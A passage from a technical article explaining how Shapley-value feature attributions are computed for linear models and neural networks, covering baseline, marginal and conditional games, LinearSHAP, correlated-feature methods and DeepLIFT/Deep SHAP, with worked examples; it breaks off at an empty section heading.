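# Shapley algorithms for linear models, trees and neural networks: what each one computes

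## Shapley values and the games that can be built from a model

A machine-learning model takes a list of features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and body mass index, and returns a number. A feature attribution splits that number, for one particular input, into a contribution from each feature. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular family of attributions, makes the split with the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its participants. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to propose using it to explain model predictions, in 2010.

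The Shapley formula determines each feature's attribution once every subset of features has been given a value. Getting those values is the hard part, because someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent from the model, and different decisions can give different attributions. The amount of arithmetic also roughly doubles with each extra feature. Researchers have therefore written special algorithms for linear models, decision trees and neural networks, which use the structure of the model to avoid most of the work. Some of these algorithms compute exact Shapley values and others approximate them. Two exact algorithms can still disagree, because they may assign different values to the same subsets.

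### The rule

A cooperative game, in the mathematical sense, is a function v that gives a number to every set S of players: what those players would earn if only they took part. With n players there are 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one. Write N for the set of all players. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all sets S ⊆ N that leave out i.

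The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of i to S. The factorials count orderings of the players. If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the resulting change in v, the formula gives i's average credit over all n! orderings, because exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them put the members of S before i and everyone else after. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value similarly, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Every size of coalition has the same total weight. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other player, and 1/3 for the set of both others.

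Shapley did not start from the formula. He started from axioms and proved that only this formula satisfies them, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry recounts. The list in common use today has four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same contribution to every set containing neither of them get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never changes v gets nothing.
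- Linearity: if v is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Game theorists usually set v(∅) = 0. Games built from models generally don't follow this convention, because a model still has an average output when no features are specified. For these games, efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), as *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) explains.

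### What an absent feature is

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that machine-learning models are not cooperative games by default. The features can serve as players, and a present feature takes its value from the explained input, the single input x whose prediction is being divided among the features. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an absent feature needs a value too. Three ways of supplying one are most common in the literature.

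In the baseline game, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S are taken from x and the rest from a fixed reference input b, called the baseline. This is easy to compute, but choosing b can be awkward. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender among its features and a baseline of all zeros. If 0 stands for male, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If 1 stands for male instead, and the model is adjusted to match, the same man's gender gets −10, even though the two models make identical predictions.

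The marginal game averages over many baselines. These come from a background set, usually a sample of training data, and v(S) is the mean of the hybrid's output with each row as the baseline. Because the Shapley value is linear in v, the marginal attributions are the average of the baseline attributions for each row. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, state this as a proposition for any distribution of baselines and use it to put confidence intervals on attributions. Many authors call the marginal game "interventional".

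In the conditional game, also commonly called the observational game, v(S) is the model's expected output given that the features in S have the values they have in x. On a finite data set with exact matches, this is the model's average prediction over the rows that agree with x on S. If height is in S and weight is not, v(S) for a tall person averages over the weights of tall people, whereas the marginal game averages over everyone's weights.

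Some methods use games other than these three. They may draw the value of each absent feature independently, either from that feature's own distribution or uniformly over its range. One of the best-known tree algorithms computes Shapley values for yet another game, a path-dependent one built from the training counts in the tree.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Suppose the model f = x₁ AND x₂ takes two binary features and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. We want to explain its output for the input (1,1), where f = 1. In the data, (1,1) and (0,0) each occur with probability 0.4, and (1,0) and (0,1) each occur with probability 0.1. A background set of ten rows can match these proportions exactly. The two features agree in eight of the ten rows, so they are strongly correlated.

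| Game | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Attributions (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0), weight 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Baseline (1,1), weight 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Baseline (1,0), weight 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Baseline (0,1), weight 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | (0.3, 0.3) |

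With the baseline (1,0), feature 1 already has the value it has in the explained input, so switching it changes nothing and feature 2 gets all the credit. Each entry in the marginal row is the weighted average of the four entries above it. In the last column, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3.

The conditional game differs from the marginal game only for coalitions of one feature. Among the rows with x₁ = 1, four out of five also have x₂ = 1, so v({1}) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the conditional game. The marginal game draws x₂ independently of x₁, so v({1}) is the overall frequency of x₂ = 1, which is 0.5. The formula gives φ₁ = ½(0.5 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.3 in the marginal game and φ₁ = ½(0.8 − 0.4) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.3 in the conditional game.

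The two games agree here because the features are interchangeable, which is no reason to expect agreement in general. For two players the formula rearranges to φ₁ = ½(v(N) − v(∅) + v({1}) − v({2})), so only the difference between v({1}) and v({2}) can move credit from one feature to the other. In this example that difference is zero in both games, so each feature gets half of 0.6 whatever the common value of v({1}) and v({2}) is.

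Merrick and Taly give a lopsided version of this example. Their model, again an AND function, recommends hiring an applicant for a removals firm only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. Their population is 50% men who lift well, 40% men who do not, and 10% women who do not. For a man who lifts well, the marginal attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, while the conditional ones are 0.028 and 0.472. The difference is small here, but more computation would not remove it, because both answers are correct.

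### The 2017 definition and its simplifications

The name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who define SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional game. Then, because conditional expectations are hard to get, they offer two simplifications, which they describe as optional assumptions:

1. Assume that the features are independent. The conditional expectation over the absent features becomes an ordinary average over their own distribution, which ignores the values of the present ones.
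2. Assume also that the model is linear. The average of the model's outputs becomes the model's output at the average, so one can put the mean of each absent feature straight into the input.

The independence assumption replaces the conditional game with the marginal game, and the linearity assumption replaces the marginal game with a baseline game whose baseline is the vector of feature means. Neither replacement changes the Shapley values if its assumption holds. If an assumption fails, the algorithm computes the Shapley values of a different game, and computing them more accurately does not bring them closer to the values in the original definition.

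The AND example violates both assumptions. Assuming independence changes v({1}) from 0.8 to 0.5. Assuming linearity as well requires the model's output at the feature means, (0.5, 0.5), where a logical AND is undefined, so the function has to be extended. The product x₁x₂ and the minimum of x₁ and x₂ both match AND on every input that can occur in the data, but they give different attributions. The product gives v(∅) = 0.25 and attributes 0.375 to each feature, while the minimum gives v(∅) = 0.5 and attributes 0.25 to each.

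The term "SHAP value" has been ambiguous from the start. Lundberg and Lee define it with the conditional game, but Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator they proposed alongside it, in practice uses the marginal game, as Merrick and Taly note.

### Which object the axioms are about

Lundberg and Lee also gave the axioms a new form. They consider attributions that add up to the prediction, and they ask for three properties. Local accuracy is efficiency under another name. Missingness says that a feature missing from the original input gets zero. Consistency says that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Their Theorem 1 claims that only the Shapley value has all three. (The formula printed with the theorem has a slip: its weights belong to sets without feature i and its differences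 to sets with it, so the full set calls for the factorial of −1.)

The theorem relies on a 1985 result by Young that also requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee claim that symmetry is redundant in their setting, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and restores symmetry as a fourth condition, which makes the theorem sound. A simple example shows why symmetry is needed. A method that credits each feature with its marginal contribution in one fixed ordering still produces attributions that add up, and it never lowers a feature's credit when its contributions rise. But with the baseline (0,0) and the ordering "1, then 2", this method assigns (0, 1) to the two features of the AND model, even though they play identical roles.

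A larger problem is that these theorems describe only the set function v, not the model it is built from. Van Batenburg notes that the attributions depend on the model only through v, so the model's behavior on inputs that never enter v has no effect on them. Chen and colleagues stress that every variant satisfies every axiom for its own game, but readers can easily conclude from this that the axioms describe the model.

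The conditional game can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model in Merrick and Taly's removals firm example ignores lifting and recommends every man. For the same applicant, the marginal game gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting, while the conditional game gives 0.05 to each. Every good lifter in the population is male, so learning that someone lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Lifting is therefore not a dummy in the conditional game, even though it is one in the model, and the dummy axiom still holds. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, build a similar case and conclude that the axioms have no natural interpretation for a set function made from conditional expectations.

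The marginal game has the same problem with symmetry. The model that requires both maleness and lifting treats its two features identically, and the explained applicant has a 1 in both, but the marginal attributions were 0.05 and 0.45. They differ because absent features are drawn from the population, where nine applicants in ten are men and only half lift well. A single baseline with the same value in both features would make the attributions equal. Researchers have long disagreed about whether credit for an unused feature is an error or useful information about correlations. The uniqueness theorem cannot resolve this disagreement, because it applies only after a game has been chosen.

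### Three questions inside the word "exact"

When a paper or a software manual calls an algorithm exact, three separate things may be at issue.

One difference between Shapley algorithms is which game they solve. An exact solution of the marginal game is generally wrong for the conditional game, and vice versa.

The games also differ in whether v(S) is known exactly. In the baseline game it always is, because v(S) is a single model output. In the marginal game, v(S) is known exactly if the background set defines the game, since it is then a finite average. If the background set is a sample standing in for a whole population, the average only estimates v(S) and has sampling error, which can be large. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of hourly bicycle rentals from a model with five features, and so only 32 sets to evaluate. With 100 randomly drawn baselines, the hour of the day got an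 attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

For the conditional game, v(S) is almost never known outside toy examples because, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional distribution is typically unknown. Averaging over matching rows works in the AND example, where half the rows have x₁ = 1, but it fails with continuous features. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which may leave only the explained input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every feature value of the explained input is unique in the data, conditioning on any nonempty S leaves only that row. The first feature in each ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution regardless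 of the model. The usual remedies replace the true game with an estimated one by accepting near matches, assuming that the data follow a normal distribution, or training a second model to predict the conditional expectations.

Algorithms also differ in whether they compute the Shapley values of their game exactly. Going through all the sets gives the exact values, up to rounding, while averaging over a random sample of orderings gives an estimate.

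The three answers can be combined in almost any way. If we fit a normal distribution to the data, compute every v(S) from it and apply the Shapley formula in full, we get the exact Shapley values of the fitted game, but only estimates of those of the true conditional game. If we sample a thousand orderings in a baseline game, we know v exactly, but the attributions still have sampling error. From here on, we call an algorithm "exact" if it returns the Shapley values of a stated game up to rounding, with no sampling or approximation.

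### Owen's diagonal formula

A third way to write the Shapley value is less familiar than the other two but often more convenient for algorithms. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended v from sets to probabilities. Let each feature j be present with probability qⱼ, independently of the others, and let F(q₁, …, qₙ) be the expected value of v. F is linear in each qⱼ separately, and when every probability is 0 or 1, F equals v for the set of features that are present.

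Because of that linearity, the derivative of F with respect to qᵢ is the expected v with feature i present minus the expected v with it absent. In other words, it is the expected marginal contribution of i to a random set of the others. Now give every feature the same probability q and integrate from 0 to 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂qᵢ (q, …, q) dq.

The path of integration is the main diagonal of the cube. At the point q on the diagonal, a particular set S of s features without i is drawn with probability qˢ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ. The integral of that expression from 0 to 1 is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the weight in Shapley's formula. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) identifies this Beta integral as the basis of the proof. Intuitively, suppose every player arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then a random ordering, and a player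 who arrives at moment q finds each of the others already there with probability q.

For the marginal game of the AND example, F = 0.4 + 0.1q₁ + 0.1q₂ + 0.4q₁q₂. Its derivative with respect to q₁ on the diagonal is 0.1 + 0.4q, which integrates to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. For the conditional game the derivative is 0.4 − 0.2q, which integrates to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The marginal game's derivative increases with q because both features must be 1, so feature 1 contributes more when feature 2 is more likely to be present. In the conditional game it decreases, since feature 2, when present, already provides most of the information.

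The formula is useful when F has a compact form. For an AND of n features with a baseline of all zeros, v is 1 for the full set and 0 for every other set, so F is the product of all the qⱼ. The derivative on the diagonal is qⁿ⁻¹, which integrates to 1/n, so each feature gets 1/n without listing any sets. The 2025 paper applies the same method to v(S) = 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ), where the product is over the members of S, and reduces the sum over sets to pᵢ times the integral of a polynomial of degree n − 1. When F has no compact form, *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) proposes drawing q at random or stepping it along a grid, sampling sets that include each feature with probability q, and averaging the marginal contributions.

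Here q is the probability that a feature is present. The Aumann–Shapley value, which underlies integrated gradients for neural networks, also integrates along a straight line, but that line runs through feature values, from the baseline to the input being explained.

### Why enumeration is so expensive

The direct way to get exact Shapley values is to compute v for every set of features and apply the formula. Each feature is either in or out, so n features make 2ⁿ sets. Ten features give 1,024 sets and twenty give 1,048,576. One of Chen and colleagues' benchmark data sets has 79 features, which give about 6 × 10²³ sets. In the marginal game, each v(S) is an average over the background rows, so explaining one prediction with twenty features and 100 background rows takes about 105 million model evaluations. Going through every ordering would take far longer, since twenty features have about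 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

All features share the same table of v(S), so the number of evaluations is not multiplied by n, and v(N) is the prediction itself, which needs no separate calculation. But an exact algorithm that treats v as a black box must evaluate every other set. Every v(S) enters the formula for φᵢ with a nonzero weight, so changing a single entry of the table changes the answer, and an algorithm that skipped that entry would miss the change. Sampling methods skip entries, which introduces error. To stay exact with fewer evaluations, an algorithm must use knowledge of f that determines many values of v at once, as the product form of F did for the AND of n features.

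## Linear models: the closed form and its version for correlated features, 2010 to 2020

A linear model computes f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ. Each feature adds its own term, which does not depend on the other features. Computing Shapley values in the marginal game therefore takes one multiplication per feature instead of an evaluation of all 2ⁿ feature sets. The conditional game is harder to compute because a present feature also changes the expected values of the absent ones.

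### The closed form

Let μⱼ be the mean of feature j over the background set. In the marginal game a present feature contributes βⱼxⱼ to v(S), and an absent one contributes βⱼμⱼ on average:

v(S) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ (over j in S) + Σ βⱼμⱼ (over j not in S).

Adding feature i to S replaces βᵢμᵢ with βᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone. The marginal contribution is therefore the same in every ordering, and so is its average:

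φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

This formula, called LinearSHAP, needs one pass over the background rows to find the means, then one subtraction and one multiplication per feature. With twenty features and 100 background rows, enumeration takes 105 million model evaluations. LinearSHAP is exact for the marginal game of the given background set. If the rows are a sample from a larger population, the only error in feature i's value is the error in its sample mean, multiplied by βᵢ.

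In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) work through the model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features uniform on [−1, 1]. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the contributions are 2 × 1/2 = 1 and −3 × 1/3 = −1. They cancel, so the prediction equals the mean prediction, 4.

Lundberg and Lee credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the formula, but the quantity is older. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call it "situational importance" and cite a 1982 book on regression by Achen. They added the link to Shapley values. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) had already defined their Shapley game for classifiers, with absent features averaged uniformly over their possible values, but it did not include the linear formula. In the 2014 paper, they start from the formula and look for a generalization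 to models whose features interact.

Earlier methods tried to extend the linear formula to other models by averaging out one feature at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. This gives the right answer for a linear model, because a feature's effect is the same whichever other features are known. It fails for x₁ OR x₂ at the input (1,1), where averaging out either feature leaves the output at 1, so both features get zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the effect of adding each feature to every subset of the others. If the two features are independent and uniform on {0, 1}, v(∅) = 3/4 and every other v(S) is 1, so each feature gets ½ × 1/4 + ½ × 0 = 1/8.

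### Independence and the mean baseline

Lundberg and Lee state the closed form under the assumption that the features are independent, which they need because their target is the conditional game. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the formula for that game under the same assumption. The derivation above doesn't require independence, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms are correlated. LinearSHAP is therefore exact for the marginal game even on correlated data.

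The formula uses only the feature means of the background set, so a single baseline, the vector of those means, gives the same attributions as the whole set, as the 2022 review by Chen and colleagues notes. Among continuous models, only linear ones have this property for every background set. By efficiency, the attributions add up to f(x) − v(∅), so the two sets of attributions can agree only if the model's output at the mean equals its mean output over the background set. A continuous f that meets this condition for every background set of two rows must be linear.

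Replacing the background data with its mean can change the attributions even when a model only adds up curved functions of single features. For example, suppose f(x) = x², the background values of x are −1 and 1 equally often, and we want to explain the output at x = 1. The output is 1 for both background values, so the marginal attribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The mean baseline is x = 0, where the output is 0, so its attribution is 1 − 0 = 1.

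### The base value

The attributions explain the difference between the prediction and the base value, φ₀ = v(∅). For a linear model, the base value is the mean prediction, β₀ + Σ βⱼμⱼ, as Aas and colleagues state. Lundberg and Lee's corollary on linear models instead gives φ₀ = b, where b is their symbol for the intercept β₀. Adding the attributions to b gives the prediction minus Σ βⱼμⱼ, which is zero if every feature has mean zero but generally not otherwise. This looks like a slip, because Lundberg and Lee define the base value as the expected output elsewhere in the same paper.

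Adding the attributions to the intercept instead of the mean prediction makes no difference in the example with features on [−1, 1], because the feature means are zero and the two baselines are equal. If both features are on [0, 1] instead, their means become 1/2 and the mean prediction is 4 + 1 − 1.5 = 3.5. The attributions at (1/2, 1/3) are then 0 and 0.5. Adding them to the mean prediction gives the model's prediction of 4, whereas adding them to the intercept gives 4.5. The choice of baseline does not change the attributions.

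### How the encoding of a category matters

With a baseline of zeros, the formula becomes φᵢ = βᵢxᵢ, so the attribution depends on where the feature's scale has its zero. This is why, in the gender example from Chen and colleagues, the man's attribution changed from 0 to −10 when the code for male changed from 0 to 1 and the coefficient from 10 to −10. With a mean baseline, his attribution is the same under both codings. If there are equal numbers of men and women, it is 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5 under the first and −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 under the second.

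Categorical features with more than two levels need more care, even with a mean baseline. Analysts usually give each level except the reference its own 0/1 column. Suppose levels A, B and C are equally common and add 0, 3 and 6 to the prediction, and we explain an input with level B.

| Reference level | Attributions with mean baseline | Sum | Sum with zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | column B: 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2; column C: 6 × (0 − 1/3) = −2 | 0 | 3 |
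| C | column A: −6 × (0 − 1/3) = 2; column B: −3 × (1 − 1/3) = −2 | 0 | −3 |

Column B's attribution is 2 or −2 depending on which level the analyst left out, so it means little on its own. The attributions for the category's columns sum to 0 either way, which is correct because level B is exactly average. With a zero baseline, the sum also depends on which level was left out, because that level becomes the baseline.

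### Logistic models

A logistic regression computes a linear score z = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The closed form is exact for the log-odds, and LinearSHAP software attributes the log-odds to the features, according to the documentation of one implementation, PlexusOne. The closed form does not hold for the probability, because the S-shaped curve makes each feature's effect on the probability depend on the other features.

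For a logistic model with log-odds z = 2x₁ + 4x₂, input (1,1) and baseline (0,0), the log-odds attributions are 2 and 4. The predicted probability is 0.500 with neither feature present, 0.881 with only feature 1, 0.982 with only feature 2 and 0.998 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.381 if it enters first but only 0.016 if it enters second. Averaging over the two orderings gives probability attributions of 0.198 for feature 1 and 0.299 for feature 2. Rescaling the log-odds attributions to the same total would give 0.166 and 0.332, so it doesn't recover the probability attributions. Computing exact Shapley values for the probability is hard in general.

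Converting the base value from log-odds to a probability doesn't give the mean probability either. If half the background rows have log-odds of 0 and half have 6, the mean log-odds are 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953, but the mean probability is 0.749.

### Two correlated features

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues worked out the conditional game for linear models. A linear model's expected output is its output at the expected input, so v(S) = f(E[x | x_S]), where x_S stands for the known values. Computing v(S) therefore requires only the conditional means of the absent features. Chen and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which these means have a simple formula.

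The two-feature case fits on a few lines. Let both features be standardized, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. The expected value of x₂ given x₁ is rx₁, and the reverse is rx₂. So

- v(∅) = β₀
- v({1}) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂rx₁
- v({2}) = β₀ + β₂x₂ + β₁rx₂
- v({1,2}) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Feature 1 adds β₁x₁ + rβ₂x₁ when it enters first and β₁x₁ − rβ₁x₂ when it enters second. The average is

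φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (r/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂),

and φ₂ is the same with the indices swapped. The first term is the marginal attribution. The second term is a transfer between the two features, since φ₂ contains the same amount with the opposite sign, and it vanishes when r = 0.

If β = (1, 0), the model doesn't use feature 2. For x = (1, 1) and r = 0.8, the marginal attributions are (1, 0). The transfer is 0.4 × (0 − 1) = −0.4, so the conditional attributions are (0.6, 0.4). The expected value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.8 once x₂ = 1 is known, and feature 2 gets half of that rise.

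Credit can also move the other way. For x = (1, −1) the prediction is still 1, but the conditional attributions are (1.4, −0.4). When feature 2 is −1, the expected value of feature 1 is −0.8, so feature 1 gets extra credit for being positive.

### The matrices in the general case

With n features the same calculation needs some linear algebra. Let μ be the vector of means and Σ the covariance matrix. Under the Gaussian assumption, the expected values of the absent features are

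μ_absent + Σ_absent,present (Σ_present,present)⁻¹ (x_present − μ_present).

The expected value of each absent feature is its mean plus a weighted sum of the present features' deviations from their means, where the weights are regression coefficients. This is linear in x and μ, so for every set S of present features there is a matrix M_S such that E[x | x_S] = μ + M_S(x − μ).

Everything that depends on S is now in M_S, so the averaging over sets can happen before anyone chooses an input to explain. The 2022 review writes the result as φᵢ = βᵀAᵢμ + βᵀBᵢx. Here Bᵢ is the Shapley-weighted average of M_{S∪{i}} − M_S over the sets S without i, and Aᵢ is the matching average for the terms in μ. Since the weights on x and μ in each conditional expectation add up to the identity matrix, Aᵢ = −Bᵢ, and the formula shortens to

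φᵢ = βᵀBᵢ(x − μ).

For two standardized features, B₁ has the rows (1, −r/2) and (r/2, 0). Multiplying B₁ by (β₁, β₂) on the left and by x on the right gives back the formula for φ₁.

The matrices depend on the covariances but not on the coefficients or the input being explained, so the same matrices work for every prediction and every linear model on the same features. They also work for a model with several outputs, because its Shapley attributions split into a separate set for each output, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows.

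Computing the matrices is the slow part. Each set S requires a matrix inversion, which takes on the order of n³ steps, and n features have 2ⁿ sets. Chen and colleagues give the total as O(n³2ⁿ). With twenty features, that means about a million inversions. They therefore propose averaging over a random sample of orderings or sets, which the SHAP software library does with 1,000 samples by default. They argue that sampling the matrices is quicker than sampling each explanation separately, because the estimate has to converge only once.

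All explanations reuse the same estimated matrices, so they share the same sampling error, and averaging attributions over many people does not remove it. Efficiency still holds, at least if one samples whole orderings. Along any ordering, the differences M_{S∪{i}} − M_S add up to the identity matrix, so the attributions add up to f(x) minus the mean prediction no matter how few orderings one draws.

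### When the data are not Gaussian

The 2022 review calls the Gaussian method biased for data that are not multivariate Gaussian, and adds that real data rarely are.

For a linear model, though, the formula is exact as long as the conditional means are right. It is therefore exact for two binary features, even though they are far from Gaussian. The mean of one given the other takes at most two values, one for each value of the other feature, and a straight line can pass through any two such points.

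The Gaussian method gives wrong values when the relationship between features is curved. Let x₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let x₂ = x₁², and let the model return x₂. The two features have zero correlation, so the method treats them as independent. At the input (1, 1) it gives (0, 1/3), since the mean of x₂ is 2/3. In the true conditional game, either feature alone determines that the output is 1, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets 1/6. More data would not remove the error, because the true correlation is zero.

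### Experiments on linear models

In the first of four experiments in their 2020 paper, Chen, Janizek and their co-authors simulated the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ with normally distributed features and explained the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the attributions were (1, 2, 3) in both games, and sampling added no error because every feature ordering gives the same attributions. With correlated features, the conditional game divided the credit among them, and the estimates converged more slowly as the correlation increased, judging by their spread over 20 repetitions.

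By the formulas above, if only features 2 and 3 are correlated, at 0.8, the exact attributions are (1, 2.4, 2.6). If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.8, they are about (1.84, 2, 2.16). As the correlation approaches 1 in all pairs, each feature's attribution approaches 2, and the attributions no longer show that the coefficients differ by a factor of three.

The second experiment used real data on 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health survey, collected from 1999 to 2014. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Its AUC on the test data was 0.772, so it ranked a random person who died above a random survivor about 77% of the time. The inputs did not include body mass index.

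Body mass index got zero credit in the marginal game but clear credit in the conditional game, where the shares of the other features shrank. When the conditional game included only the model's own four features, the results stayed close to the marginal ones. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which features the analyst includes, even if the model doesn't use them all. The paper suggests that if a lender drops a protected characteristic from a model but keeps close substitutes for it, the conditional game can expose the dependence, as can ordinary correlation analysis.

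In the third experiment, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the log-odds far more than following the conditional one.

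I would not read much into the size of that gap, because the test is designed in a way that favors the marginal game. Setting feature i to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly −βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the marginal attribution with its sign reversed, so no other ranking can do better at any step. The experiment confirms that conditional attributions are a poor guide to changing this model's output one input at a time. It doesn't show what would happen if an applicant changed something in real life and other features changed too as a result.

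The conditional game did better in the fourth experiment, which used gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia. A drug response was simulated as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus Gaussian noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to zero, and the genes were ranked by their average absolute attribution under each game. Both rankings beat chance, but the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a true gene can end up with a coefficient of zero. Its marginal attribution is then also zero, but it still receives credit in the conditional game through its correlation with the gene that the lasso kept.

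An elastic net adds a second penalty to the lasso's, which spreads the coefficients over correlated features. Its marginal ranking recovered more true genes than the lasso's did. The paper describes this approach as about as effective as the lasso with conditional attributions. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices from 1,000 samples took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

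## DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, 2017 to 2022

The closed form for linear models can handle only some of the steps in a neural network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a linear step, and then passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative sums with zero. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) replaces each curve with the straight line through two of its points, one for the baseline and one for the input being explained. Every step is then linear, and one backward pass through the network gives every feature's attribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method. In the same year, Lundberg and Lee adapted it to approximate Shapley values and called the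 result Deep SHAP.

### A baseline pass and a backward pass

DeepLIFT explains the difference between f(x) and f(b), where x is the explained input and b is a single baseline. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on b and record the value of every neuron.
2. Run it on x and record the values again.
3. Subtract, which gives a difference Δt for every neuron t and Δxᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ for every feature.
4. Work backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among its inputs.

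The shares of a neuron's difference must add up to the whole. Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement summation-to-delta, and for the network as a whole it is efficiency in the baseline game. If C(x, t) is the share of Δt that input x gets, the multiplier is m(x, t) = C(x, t)/Δx. Multipliers combine in the same way as derivatives. If the features feed neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, and these feed an output z, then

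m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z).

Feature i's attribution is (xᵢ − bᵢ) times its multiplier for the final output. The multiplier covers the whole step from the baseline b to the explained input x, whereas a derivative describes an infinitesimal change.

For a weighted sum y = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the linear rule sets the multiplier of input i to its weight wᵢ, so the input's share is wᵢΔxᵢ. This is the closed-form Shapley value for a linear model with baseline b.

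The Rescale rule applies to activation functions. If y = g(h), then h is the only input, so the rule attributes all of Δy to it, and its multiplier is Δy/Δh. When h is nearly the same for x and b, this division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative of g instead.

The method is partly meant to explain outputs that have stopped responding to small changes. For example, 1 − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂) computes x₁ OR x₂ on binary inputs. At (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, and the gradient is zero, so methods based on single-feature changes or gradients assign zero to both features. With the baseline (0, 0), the sum inside the relu goes from 1 to −1 and the relu's output goes from 1 to 0, so the relu's multiplier is ½. Each feature contributes −1 to the change in the sum, −½ to the change in the relu's output and +½ to the change in the final output. The attributions,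 (0.5, 0.5), are the exact Shapley values of the baseline game.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For relu(x − 10), multiplying the gradient by the input gives 0 just below x = 10 and about 10 just above it. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT's attribution instead rises smoothly from 0 as x passes 10.

For a classifier, the analyst still has to choose which output to explain. Suppose the output is the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = x₁ + x₂, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. The input (50, 0) gets attributions of about (0.5, 0), while (100, 100) gets about (0.25, 0.25). Feature 1 gets less credit in the second case, although it adds twice as much to the score z. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the score instead of the probability. With several classes, they also subtract each feature's mean contribution across classes from its contribution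 to each class, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### The RevealCancel rule

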